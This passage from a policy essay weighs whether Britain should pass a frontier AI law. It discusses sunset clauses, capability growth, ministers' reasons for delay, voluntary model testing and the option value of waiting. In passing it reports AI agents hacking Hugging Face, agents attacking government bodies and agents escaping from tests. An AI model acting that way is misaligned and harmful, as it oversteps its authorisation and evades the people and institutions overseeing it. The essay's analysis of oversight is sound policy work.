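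Gersen suggests that legislators may also take less care over a law because it is temporary. The 2014 data retention Act fits this suggestion, since the promise that it would expire made a rushed debate easier to accept.

### What companies do with a deadline

A company may spend little on complying with a law that could soon expire. Suppose a developer pays £3 million a year for staff to check its models by hand, and a £7 million automated system would cut that to £1 million. Under a permanent law, the developer would recover the £7 million in three and a half years. If the law lasts two years, with an even chance of renewal for two more, the expected saving is £4 million plus half of another £4 million, or £6 million. That is less than the price of the system, so the developer will keep checking by hand.

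Ranchordás notes that Congress renewed American wind power tax credits for three years at a time, although a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop, and that the uncertainty slowed long-term investment. Similar uncertainty about an AI law would probably affect developers less, because they replace their models much more often than energy companies replace turbines. It could still matter for a longer-term investment, such as a data centre built to keep out foreign spies.

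Gersen points out that if companies expect an experimental law to end and do little to comply, the law will look ineffective, and the legislature may end it for that reason.

Each renewal also gives companies a new chance to lobby, and opponents have an advantage because the law lapses if they block the renewal bill. This is a particular problem for frontier AI, where a few large companies would bear most of the costs and the benefits would be spread across the public. If the whole American email Act of 1986 had been about to expire, the few senators who blocked attempts to fix it could have threatened the protection for newer messages too. Congress might well have renewed the Act unchanged, with the 180-day rule still in it.

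A sunset clause can end a law that people still need. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire, although the guns had not changed in a way that made the ban obsolete. Gersen cites reporting that blamed the expiry on lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics.

A British AI Act passed in November 2023 with a three-year limit would have expired in November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Parliament would almost certainly have renewed it, perhaps in a hurry and without much revision. In a year without such an incident, a government that disliked the Act could have let it expire by not introducing a renewal bill.

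### How often would an AI law need reviewing?

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

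If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can manage will grow about tenfold in one year and about a hundredfold in two. The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. After one year, that would rise to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and after two years to well over a year of full-time work.

The rate itself has changed. In March 2025 METR had estimated a doubling time of about seven months.

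| Time between reviews | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 100-fold |
| 5 years | 380-fold | 100,000-fold |

A drafter who used the older estimate and accepted roughly tenfold growth between reviews would have chosen a two-year interval. At the newer rate, the same interval allows hundredfold growth. The five-year figures are simple extrapolations and are not reliable.

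Even a hundredfold increase in task length is only a partial guide to how unsuitable a law has become. Task length doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a model that succeeds half the time may be useless for work that needs reliability. The effect also depends on the rule. A duty to report serious incidents suits a model that works for an hour about as well as one that works for a month. A rule requiring extra security for any model able to complete an eight-hour software task would have dated much faster. In March 2025, when the best models managed about an hour, it would have singled out an unusually capable future system. By late 2026 it would have covered all the leading models, and regulators could no longer have used it to identify which of them deserved the closest attention.

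Parliament could not carefully rewrite an Act at this speed. The most thorough revision among these cases, the replacement of the 2014 data retention Act, took 29 months. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more than 250-fold in that time. The six-monthly coronavirus votes were much quicker, but MPs could not use them to amend the Act. It would have made more sense to set different review dates for different parts of a 2023 AI Act. Ministers could have reviewed thresholds and lists of tests every six months and changed them by regulation, while Parliament reviewed the main duties and the choice of measure every few years.

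Britain already handles military law in a similar way. Every five years Parliament passes a new Armed Forces Act, which MPs and peers can amend, and in each of the years between it approves a short order. This gives ministers a regular bill for correcting mistakes, without having to compete for a place in the parliamentary timetable or wait for a scandal.

Drafters would also have to decide what happens if ministers miss a deadline. If a compute threshold lapsed, no model would be covered, and companies that disliked the law would gain from delay. Parliament could instead provide for the threshold to fall to a tenth of its level unless ministers published a new decision by the deadline. Companies would then have a reason to press for a decision, although a careless minister could bring many small developers under the law by accident.

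## Does the absence of a law also become hard to change?

Sunset and review clauses need a law to attach to. If Parliament passes nothing, ministers never reach a date when they must defend that choice or see it expire. Critics of the government's 2023 position could accept that outdated rules are hard to change and reply that the absence of rules is too. In that case lock-in would not be a reason to wait, and ministers would have had to compare the lock-in of a bad law with that of no law.

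The absence of a law is locked in only if it no longer suits the risks and persists because acting has become slower or more expensive. A long delay does not prove the critics right, since a government may go for years without a law because it does not want one.

### How the price of acting can rise

If AI developers voluntarily let a government institute test their models, the institute will hire staff, agree procedures with each company and learn whom to call when a test goes wrong. A law that compelled the same access would put this cooperation at risk, because the companies might send every request to their lawyers and hand over only what the Act required. Officials therefore have more to lose by replacing the informal arrangement when it works well.

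Companies also build products around the existing rules, and later gain the strength to lobby to keep them. In a December 2025 debate published by Westminster Brief, an MP who had worked for Ofcom said that Britain had held back from regulating the internet in order to support innovation, and that large companies had then largely taken it over. The comparison with AI is rough, since online companies also grew because people join the networks their friends already use. Early in 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The committee also feared that Britain would become strategically dependent on foreign technology firms.

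That dependence can make the same law look worse each year. Suppose a law would bring benefits worth £300 million a year, but carries a 5 per cent chance that a leading developer withdraws from Britain for a year. If British users gain £2 billion a year from the developer's models, the expected loss is £100 million and the law is worth passing. Once they gain £10 billion a year, the expected loss is £500 million and the law is no longer worth passing. But more capable models may also do more damage, which would increase the benefits of the law. If those benefits also grow fivefold, to £1.5 billion a year, the law is still worth passing. Dependence therefore makes a law harder to justify over time only if it grows faster than the danger.

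Foreign governments can use trade talks to make it even harder for Britain to introduce a law, and foreign laws can become the standard that companies expect everywhere. British MPs were worried about foreign laws even before the Bletchley summit.

### The MPs' warning of August 2023

In *The governance of artificial intelligence* (31 August 2023), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill". They wrote that without quick action, other countries would "steal a march" and their frameworks "may become the default even if they are less effective" than Britain's could be. The committee's press release, *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, gave the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example of an approach that is difficult to deviate from once established.

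The IET, a British engineering institution, reported the timetable behind the warning. If the King's Speech in November 2023 contained no bill, a law could not pass before 2025, and by then the EU's AI Act might be "hard to displace". The speech contained no AI bill, and a day later MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee drew attention to the omission in *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023).

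The MPs were right that others would legislate first, but no single default has emerged. The EU uses one compute threshold, while California, New York and South Korea share a higher one and attach different duties to it. A British drafter in December 2026 can still choose between these approaches or reject them all. Foreign laws have also made a British law easier to comply with in one respect, since a developer that already publishes a safety plan for California could send the same plan to a British regulator.

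The GDPR is also an imperfect precedent. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, so the law was hard to change, but Britain had helped write it as a member state. This case shows that countries hesitate to abandon a shared standard they already apply. That could limit what a British AI law contains, but it gives ministers little reason to have no law.

The bill the MPs had in mind was also modest. It would have legally required regulators to have regard to the white paper's five principles, a duty ministers already expected to need. Passing it in 2024 would have done little to control the developers of frontier models.

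### Labour's promise and the missing bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, the government said it would seek to establish such legislation but did not list an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and put the AI Safety Institute at arm's length from ministers.

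There was already a case for a law requiring developers to share their models before release. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that some developers had not given the institute this early access, which broke the agreement made at Bletchley.

In February 2025 newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to avoid getting out of step with the new Trump administration. By June they had postponed it again, to the next parliamentary session at the earliest, and wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, over which AI companies and the creative industries were in a bitter dispute. A short bill about testing might have passed without much trouble, but a bill that also had to settle who pays for training data had many more opponents. American senators had similarly stalled the Email Privacy Act by trying to attach other subjects to it.

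Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle in September 2025, promised legislation to fill any gaps in AI regulation, but nobody had made a full list of them. In February 2026 Chi Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan had not seen an analysis covering AI as a whole, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ministers had instead looked for harms in particular areas, found that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, and asked Parliament for a power to include them.

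Looking for one harm at a time suits a government that wants to fix urgent problems quickly, but it tends to miss gaps that have not hurt anyone yet. A promise to fill gaps also puts little pressure on ministers who have not counted them. Narayan also said in February that he had seen no reason to change the institute's design to improve its access to models. Keir Starmer left office in the summer of 2026 without introducing the bill, so the plan for compulsory testing lapsed.

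Andy Burnham's government soon faced two committees that wanted legislation. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body that could set codes of practice and punish companies (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed its ten gaps and recommended targeted laws to fill them. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee a company would act when its own safety assessment differed from the public one.

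The government answered the human rights committee on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham told senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. Almost two and a half years after Labour's first King's Speech, the government still had no timetable for a bill.

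### The reasons ministers gave

| When | Who | Main reason against legislating |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | Conservative ministers | Rules would soon go out of date, and the risks were poorly understood |
| February 2026 | Narayan | Existing laws cover AI, and "static" regulation may fit it badly |
| July 2026 | Narayan | Voluntary cooperation already gives Britain access to new models |
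| September 2026 | The government, on an emergency "kill switch" | Blocking a model in Britain does little if it is available elsewhere |
| Around the start of October 2026 | Narayan | Copyright law and a lack of infrastructure already prevent anyone from building superintelligence in Britain |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham | International principles should come first |
| 6 December 2026 | Jonathan Reynolds, Business Secretary | A British law could cost the country access to frontier models |

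The obsolescence argument had almost disappeared by 2026. AI was by then advancing faster, so ministers who believed the argument should have pressed it harder. Narayan came closest with his remark about static regulation, which he made to explain why the government was trying out more flexible methods. In September a government spokesperson almost reversed the argument, suggesting that the existing framework, which had no frontier AI law, might itself go out of date. The spokesperson said "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

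Ministers can give different reasons over time and still be sincere. The Conservatives lost power in 2024, and Burnham did not have to share Sunak's opinions or Starmer's. A minister can also have several reasons and mention only the one that answers the question asked. Checking whether each reason was good at the time is more useful than asking whether it was sincere.

### "Capability, not statute"

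On 8 July 2026 Narayan gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, which later produced the list of ten gaps. According to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he told MPs that no country outside the United States, as far as he knew, had a legal right to receive models before release. Yet Britain was the only other country able to test unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It had won this access through "capability, not statute", meaning that companies cooperated because the institute's staff were good at the work. He asked, "What is the rationale for switching from that mechanism to an alternative mechanism?"

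This closely resembles the first mechanism of entrenchment. In February 2024 ministers described voluntary promises as an early stage and binding rules as something every country would eventually need. By July 2026 Narayan was treating the voluntary arrangement as the established system, which a law would have to outperform. He did not rule out a law and said one might be a helpful improvement at some point.

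Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, questioned how well the arrangement worked. He said the institute had been unable to verify whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, and had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail, but he called Britain's access "very tenuous".

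An arrangement's fragility can be a reason to legislate or to leave it alone. Maynard wanted something firmer because a company could stop cooperating at any time. Narayan feared that a clumsy attempt at this would end the arrangement. The companies are mostly based in America, where a British court order has limited force.

The American government then showed how fragile this voluntary arrangement was. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the British institute before release. The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October. Ministers had said in 2024 that they would consider a law if they lost confidence in the companies' voluntary measures. The request arguably met that condition, but a British Act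 would not have removed the American objection. Developers would have had to choose between obeying the British law and complying with the American request.

### Copyright as a substitute for an AI law

Narayan's argument at Labour's party conference was much weaker. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said superintelligence, a hypothetical AI beyond human control, was already effectively banned in Britain. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

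John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has a licence to use. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright makes training in Britain expensive and legally risky but does not ban it.

Copyright law also has little effect on training abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image generator, but accepted by the time of the trial that it had no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that part of the case. Most frontier models are American or Chinese. Even if copyright law stopped anyone from training one in Britain, it would not make a foreign developer report an accident or let officials test a model that British hospitals were about to use.

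Narayan's claim about infrastructure also conflicted with his own policy. He had told MPs in July that one of his first acts as minister was to negotiate for 100,000 AI chips, the largest deployment in Europe. He also said that government support had helped attract more than £28 billion of private investment to AI growth zones, where the state speeds up planning and power connections for data centres. A lack of computing power may prevent anyone from building superintelligence in Britain today, but the government was working hard to end that shortage.

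### Would a law cost Britain access?

Reynolds gave the newest reason on the BBC on 6 December. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that it would be "counterproductive" if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He added that the most advanced models came first from America and then, after a delay, from China.

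Britain depends on foreign models. Narayan told MPs in July that the lack of British companies at the frontier "does limit the policy space", a fairly direct admission that this dependence makes regulation harder. He wanted to reduce it by buying chips from more suppliers and building up specialised British firms, and expected Britain to have much more leverage within five years. If he is right, regulating should become easier. In the meantime, Britain is building its data centres with American chips, which may increase its dependence.

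Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said in July that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Together with the request to stop sharing unreleased models, this gives Reynolds evidence ministers did not have in 2024 that Washington would restrict access. But Britain lost access on these occasions when it had no frontier AI law, so declining to pass one does not protect that access.

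The evidence that a law would make matters worse is weaker. GovAI found no strong sign that the EU's AI Act had delayed a release. But the Act's fines had not yet begun, and compulsory tests by a foreign government would be more sensitive than the paperwork the Act mostly requires. An American company might hesitate to hand an unreleased model to British officials under threat of a fine, particularly if its own government objected.

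The strength of Reynolds's argument therefore depends on what the law would require. It has some force against compulsory testing before release, but much less against a duty to report accidents. The Straits Times says that Trump's AI task force told developers on 9 October to report security incidents with their models. A company that already had to report to the US government would hardly leave Britain because it had to report to the British government too. Protecting whistleblowers at a British office would be even less likely to drive companies away.

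The government's reason for rejecting a kill switch has similar limits. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or developers built it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, but an incident report would still help a British hospital protect itself, wherever the developer was.

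Ministers also seemed less worried about access in October, when they proposed the AI agent clause, which Smith noted would reach developers abroad. Reynolds gave his warning seven weeks later. He may have thought the clause was narrow enough to be safe, but then ministers could presumably write other narrow duties too.

### Waiting for the G20

Burnham's plan to put international agreement first partly addresses the problem of access. If many countries adopt the same safeguards, a developer gains little by leaving one of them. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham wanted Britain to act as an honest broker. By the end of November he was proposing a Manchester Compact for G20 leaders to agree at their November 2027 summit, covering human oversight, incident reporting, independent evaluation and beneficial uses of AI.

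The plan could take a long time to produce a British law. Suppose ministers introduced a bill in December 2027 and Parliament passed it a year later. If the first compute threshold then took 16 months, as the thresholds in the Online Safety Act did, it would take effect in April 2030, nearly six and a half years after the Bletchley summit. The next general election is due by August 2029, so a new government might inherit the unfinished regulations and drop them.

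Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first legally binding international agreement on AI, in September 2024. By February 2026 neither Britain nor any other signatory had ratified it. Narayan told the human rights committee that he knew of no significant obstacle, only a large amount of work.

Burnham accepted that AI might advance too quickly for governments to wait until the summit before introducing safeguards, and that the cyber bill did not deal with all the wider problems. Officials can draft a British bill while diplomats negotiate. A draft might strengthen Britain's position by giving other countries a text to discuss, but it might also annoy the American government, whose agreement Burnham needs.

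### Entrenchment or a response to new facts?

The timing suggests that entrenchment alone does not explain the delay. Labour was still promising a bill in November 2024, but ministers were holding it back by February 2025. In three months, companies could not have gained much more lobbying strength, nor could Britain have become much more dependent. Legislating became harder because American politics changed when Donald Trump returned to the White House in January, and this would have happened whether or not Britain had waited.

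Waiting still mattered, because Britain had no law in place when American opposition and lobbying by companies made one harder to pass. The EU faced both too, but its duties for general-purpose models were already in the AI Act and began on schedule. Removing them would have required a vote, whereas British ministers could abandon their plan by not introducing a bill. California is a counterexample, since it enacted a frontier AI law a year after a veto, despite federal opposition. But its developers are based there, so they could not avoid the law as easily as they could leave the British market.

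There is little direct evidence that lobbying stopped the British bill. The largest companies have easy access to ministers. For example, Burnham discussed the Manchester Compact with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the weekend before he described it to MPs. But OpenAI has publicly backed binding British rules for the few organisations that develop the most capable models, so ministers have been more reluctant to legislate than at least one of the companies they would regulate. OpenAI may want a light law now to avoid a heavier one later, or a law that also binds its rivals.

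### What could still bring a law

Parliament remains free to act, and British ministers have shown they can change their minds quickly. In July Narayan asked why Britain should switch from voluntary cooperation. By September the government had admitted that existing rules might not be enough, and in October it extended the cyber bill to AI agents. Breese lists reports in between of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Such incidents can create the urgency that the AI bill lacked in 2024 and 2025, although ministers responded with a clause about essential services rather than the wider law the committees wanted.

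The intelligence services may be harder to ignore than a parliamentary committee, since their complaints helped to bring about the 2024 changes to surveillance law. On 5 December, the day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, including models that anyone will be able to download. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

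Britain also gained the AI Security Institute while it waited. The institute has tested several generations of models and has staff who could advise on a law or help to enforce it. Its budget of £80 million a year is tiny compared with the more than £2 trillion that Metreweli said the world spends on AI, but few governments have a comparable institute. Sunak set it up without an Act, so Parliament could have passed a law in 2023 and still had the institute. Narayan would reply that companies cooperate more readily with experts who cannot punish them. He may be right, but a separate regulator could have enforced the law and left the institute to its research.

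## When is waiting to legislate the better choice?

A minister who does not legislate today can still legislate next year, probably knowing more. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Option value is the best theoretical support for the British case for waiting, though the same theory shows when waiting is a mistake.

### How waiting can be worth something

Option value arises when a decision is hard to reverse and useful information is expected later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a country could keep or clear for farming. Nobody yet knows whether the forest contains valuable genetic material. Keeping it is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case.

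Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and clearing the forest now would bring 200. A government that had to decide today would compare 200 with the average value of keeping the forest for good, (320 + 60) ÷ 2 = 190, and would clear it. A government that could wait would find out first and then pick the better use, which is worth (320 + 140) ÷ 2 = 230 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 30 more than the best immediate decision. The OECD points out that delay has no benefit if the government would learn nothing in the meantime.

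The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of an activity, and concluded that an efficient policy would then generally restrict it. Graham-Tomasi derives a test from their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (1985). Clearing the land at once makes sense only if the extra profit in the first period exceeds the chance of regretting the decision multiplied by the loss that would follow. For the forest, the extra profit would have to exceed 0.5 × (320 − 140) = 90.

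In Arrow and Fisher's case the irreversible step was clearing the land, so option value was a reason to hold developers back. People who use option value to argue against AI laws treat the law as the irreversible step. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) compares a regulator's authority to a financial option that officials can use now or keep until they know more. On this view, a new rule has to be worth more than the flexibility it uses up. Rinehart adds that waiting wouldn't leave American officials without ways to act, because they already have consumer protection law, product recall powers and more than 500 federal documents that bear on AI.

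Rinehart also argues that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". That is an odd reason to have no law, because officials detect problems partly through incident reports and access to models, and a modest law could require both.

### Applying the idea to legislation

Parisi, Fon and Ghei made the general case for lawmakers in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2004). As Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, summarise it, their model favours delay to the extent that four things are true:

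- Lawmakers cannot recover what they spend on making the law.
- The circumstances the law has to deal with are becoming more certain.
- The law will be worth more later.
- Its immediate benefits are small.

Frontier AI in 2023 met some of these conditions. Parliament can't get back the months it spends on a bill. The models of 2023 could do much less damage than later ones, so the immediate benefits of a law were probably modest and likely to grow. It is doubtful that the second condition was met. Officials have learned a great deal about AI since 2023, but the technology has also changed faster, so it isn't clear that they can now predict the next three years any better.

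### A worked example

The following figures are invented to illustrate the choice. A law that fits is worth 10 units a year more than no law, and an outdated law is worth 8 units a year less than no law. If Parliament legislates now, the law fits for one year and then has an 80 per cent chance of being outdated until Parliament or ministers amend it. If Parliament waits three years, it passes a law that fits. No law goes out of date again after that.

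The simplest comparison measures how far each plan falls short of a law that fits from the first day. Waiting loses 10 units for every year without a law, or 30 units over three years. Legislating now loses nothing in the first year. After that, there is an 80 per cent chance that the law no longer fits and is worth −8 units a year instead of 10, a difference of 18. The expected loss is therefore 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 units for each year it takes to amend the law.

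| Length of wait | Time to amend | Loss from waiting | Expected loss from legislating now | Legislating now is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 months | 30 | 7.2 | ahead by about 23 |
| 3 years | 2 years | 30 | 28.8 | ahead by about 1 |
| 3 years | 5 years | 30 | 72 | behind by 42 |
| 10 years | 5 years | 100 | 72 | ahead by 28 |

In a version of Graham-Tomasi's test, the expected loss from legislating now is the chance of regretting the law multiplied by the loss that Parliament can't quickly undo. The expected loss is therefore small if Parliament can amend the law quickly.

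### What decides the result

With a three-year wait, the two plans break even when amendment takes 30 ÷ 14.4 = 2.08 years, or about 25 months. Updates to older technology laws have taken both less and more time than that. American officials raised computer export thresholds within months, while Congress left the 180-day email rule in place for decades.

The length of the wait matters almost as much, and ministers can't be sure of it when they decide to delay. Each extra year without a law adds 10 units to the loss. If the first British threshold took effect in 2030, some six and a half years after the Bletchley summit, the loss from waiting would be 65 units. Even with a five-year amendment lag, the loss from legislating at the start would be only 7 units greater.

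The choice also depends heavily on whether an outdated law is worse than none. In the example it does damage, as a law might if it forced developers to keep using an unsafe training method after they had found a better one. But a law with an outdated compute threshold could still bring in useful incident reports from the developers it covers. If the outdated law were worth 2.5 units a year instead of doing 8 units of damage, the expected loss over a five-year lag would be 0.8 × 7.5 × 5 = 30, the same as the loss from waiting three years. An early law that kept more than a quarter of its value once outdated would therefore be better than waiting, even if Parliament took five years to repair it.

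The five-year lag also assumes that an existing law makes reform harder. The early law goes out of date after one year and stays that way until year six, yet a Parliament that had waited would pass a good law in year three. Parliament could presumably use the same bill to replace the old law, unless the old law made that harder. It might, if companies that had paid to comply defended the old rules or ministers felt that they had already dealt with AI. But someone who favours waiting has to show that the old law itself would delay reform, because a general shortage of parliamentary time would delay a first law too. Otherwise, the lag can't exceed two years and legislating now is slightly better.

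Assuming a six-month lag favours early legislation too much. It means someone corrects the law after 18 months, while the case for waiting assumes that Parliament needs three years to learn how to write a law that fits. Ministers could easily reset a number that soon, but if they had chosen the wrong thing to measure, they might not find out until year three, and the lag would again be two years. On these numbers, the two options would then be nearly equal.

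The example also assumes that the later law never goes out of date, which favours waiting. Suppose instead that it had a 40 per cent chance of going out of date after a year and also took five years to amend. Waiting would then lose a further 0.4 × 18 × 5 = 36 units, and its lead over legislating now would fall from 42 units to 6. If the later law were as likely to go out of date as the early one, waiting would be 30 units behind. A corrected early law might also go out of date again, which would narrow that gap. Still, waiting is the better choice only if Parliament learns how to write a more durable law.

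A single total can hide who loses from the delay. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, partly because it changes which groups gain and lose. Suppose the 10 units a year consist of 14 units of benefit to the public minus 4 units of cost to AI companies. A three-year wait then saves the companies 12 units, while the public loses 42. The companies would have good reason to recommend waiting even when the country as a whole would lose by it.

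### Harm that nobody can undo

In the example, a year without a law causes 10 units of harm but no lasting damage. Some harms are permanent, however, and *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) adapts the earlier theory to cases where failing to act is the irreversible mistake. If a government lets pollution build up in a lake, the trout may die out and another species may take their place, so the trout don't return even when the water is clean again. Option value favours acting early in such cases, because a government that controls the pollution and later learns that the lake was safe can allow the pollution to resume.

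Frontier AI offers fairly close parallels. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, and so are deaths in an attack that a model made possible. If Parliament delays a duty to check such models before release, it may not learn that the duty was necessary until it is too late to prevent the harm. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) calls taking precautions early "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn", and compares the price of those precautions to what an investor pays for an option.

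The case for waiting also depends on how quickly harm arrives compared with knowledge. In a climate example, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. In AI the harm might well come first, because a developer can train and release a new model in less time than Parliament usually needs for an inquiry and a bill.

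An early law helps only if it still works when the danger arrives. Waiting three years leaves the country without a law for three years. Legislating now leaves it with an outdated law for an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 years if amendment takes two years, or 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if amendment takes five. In the five-year case, a law that no longer protected against catastrophe at all would leave the public exposed for longer than waiting would. This strengthens the case for broadly worded duties to guard against the worst harms.

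Fagan and Khan add that an early law can encourage people to prepare. In their model, a crisis may arrive at any time, and lawmakers choose when a protective measure takes effect. Citizens take precautions that make the measure work better if they expect it soon, but not if they expect it to arrive after the crisis. Similarly, a developer that expects a containment duty next year has reason to design its test systems for it now. The comparison is imperfect because the model assumes that citizens and lawmakers want the same outcome, and AI companies may want a different one from lawmakers.

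### Learning from a law in force

Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives whether or not the government acts. The advice to wait for better evidence about AI rests on the same assumption, which is often wrong. If developers were legally required to report incidents, officials would learn how often agents escape from tests, including cases that developers would prefer to keep quiet. Officials would also learn which definitions companies misunderstood and what compliance cost. A government that waits has to rely on voluntary disclosures, leaks and other countries' experience.

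Legislating early can compare much better with waiting if it helps Parliament learn faster. Suppose that, without reports from developers, Parliament needed five years to learn enough to write a law that fits, but with an early law it needed only three. Parliament could then correct the early law in year three, after a two-year lag. Waiting would lose 50 units and legislating now would lose 28.8, so the advantage of legislating now would grow from about 1 unit to about 21.

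But some laws prevent regulators from learning. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose effects become clear only once they are under way, when undoing them is costly. If a regulator refused to license any new kind of AI agent, it would never see how people used them or what went wrong. It could learn more by allowing some agents onto the market, requiring reports and keeping the power to withdraw them.

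Companies may try to weaken that power. According to Bocconi University's summary of the research, businesses can deliberately make a later reversal more expensive, for instance by combining two platforms soon after a merger. In the study, this possibility is a reason to step in earlier. An AI company could do something similar by making its agents so central to hospitals or banks that ministers would be unwilling to switch them off.

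### Lost innovation can be permanent too

The strongest reply available to supporters of waiting is that lost innovation is also irreversible. Sunstein accepts that every loss is permanent in one sense, because nobody can get the time back. If an oil project in Alaska is delayed by five years, people don't have the oil when they otherwise would. If an AI rule delayed a new medicine by two years, repealing the rule wouldn't help the patients who had died waiting for the medicine.

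Industries can be hard to win back as well. If a badly written law persuaded a leading developer to put its laboratory in another country, staff would settle there, and suppliers and start-ups would gather nearby. Parliament could correct the law in six months and still not recover the laboratory. In the worked example, a lasting loss of 30 units whenever the early law went out of date would add 0.8 × 30 = 24 to the expected loss from legislating now. That would cancel the lead of nearly 23 that legislating now has over waiting, even with the six-month lag.

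The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where acting may waste money a government can't recover and waiting may allow warming it can't reverse. Since either choice can lead to an irreversible loss, the better one depends on how large and likely each loss is. It may be worth accepting a small but permanent loss of investment to avoid a catastrophe.

These losses, like the risk of losing access to foreign models, depend on what the law requires. A company can drop a reporting procedure if Parliament repeals the duty, but repeal would not recover money already spent on rebuilding data centres or time lost while useful products were held back for a licence.
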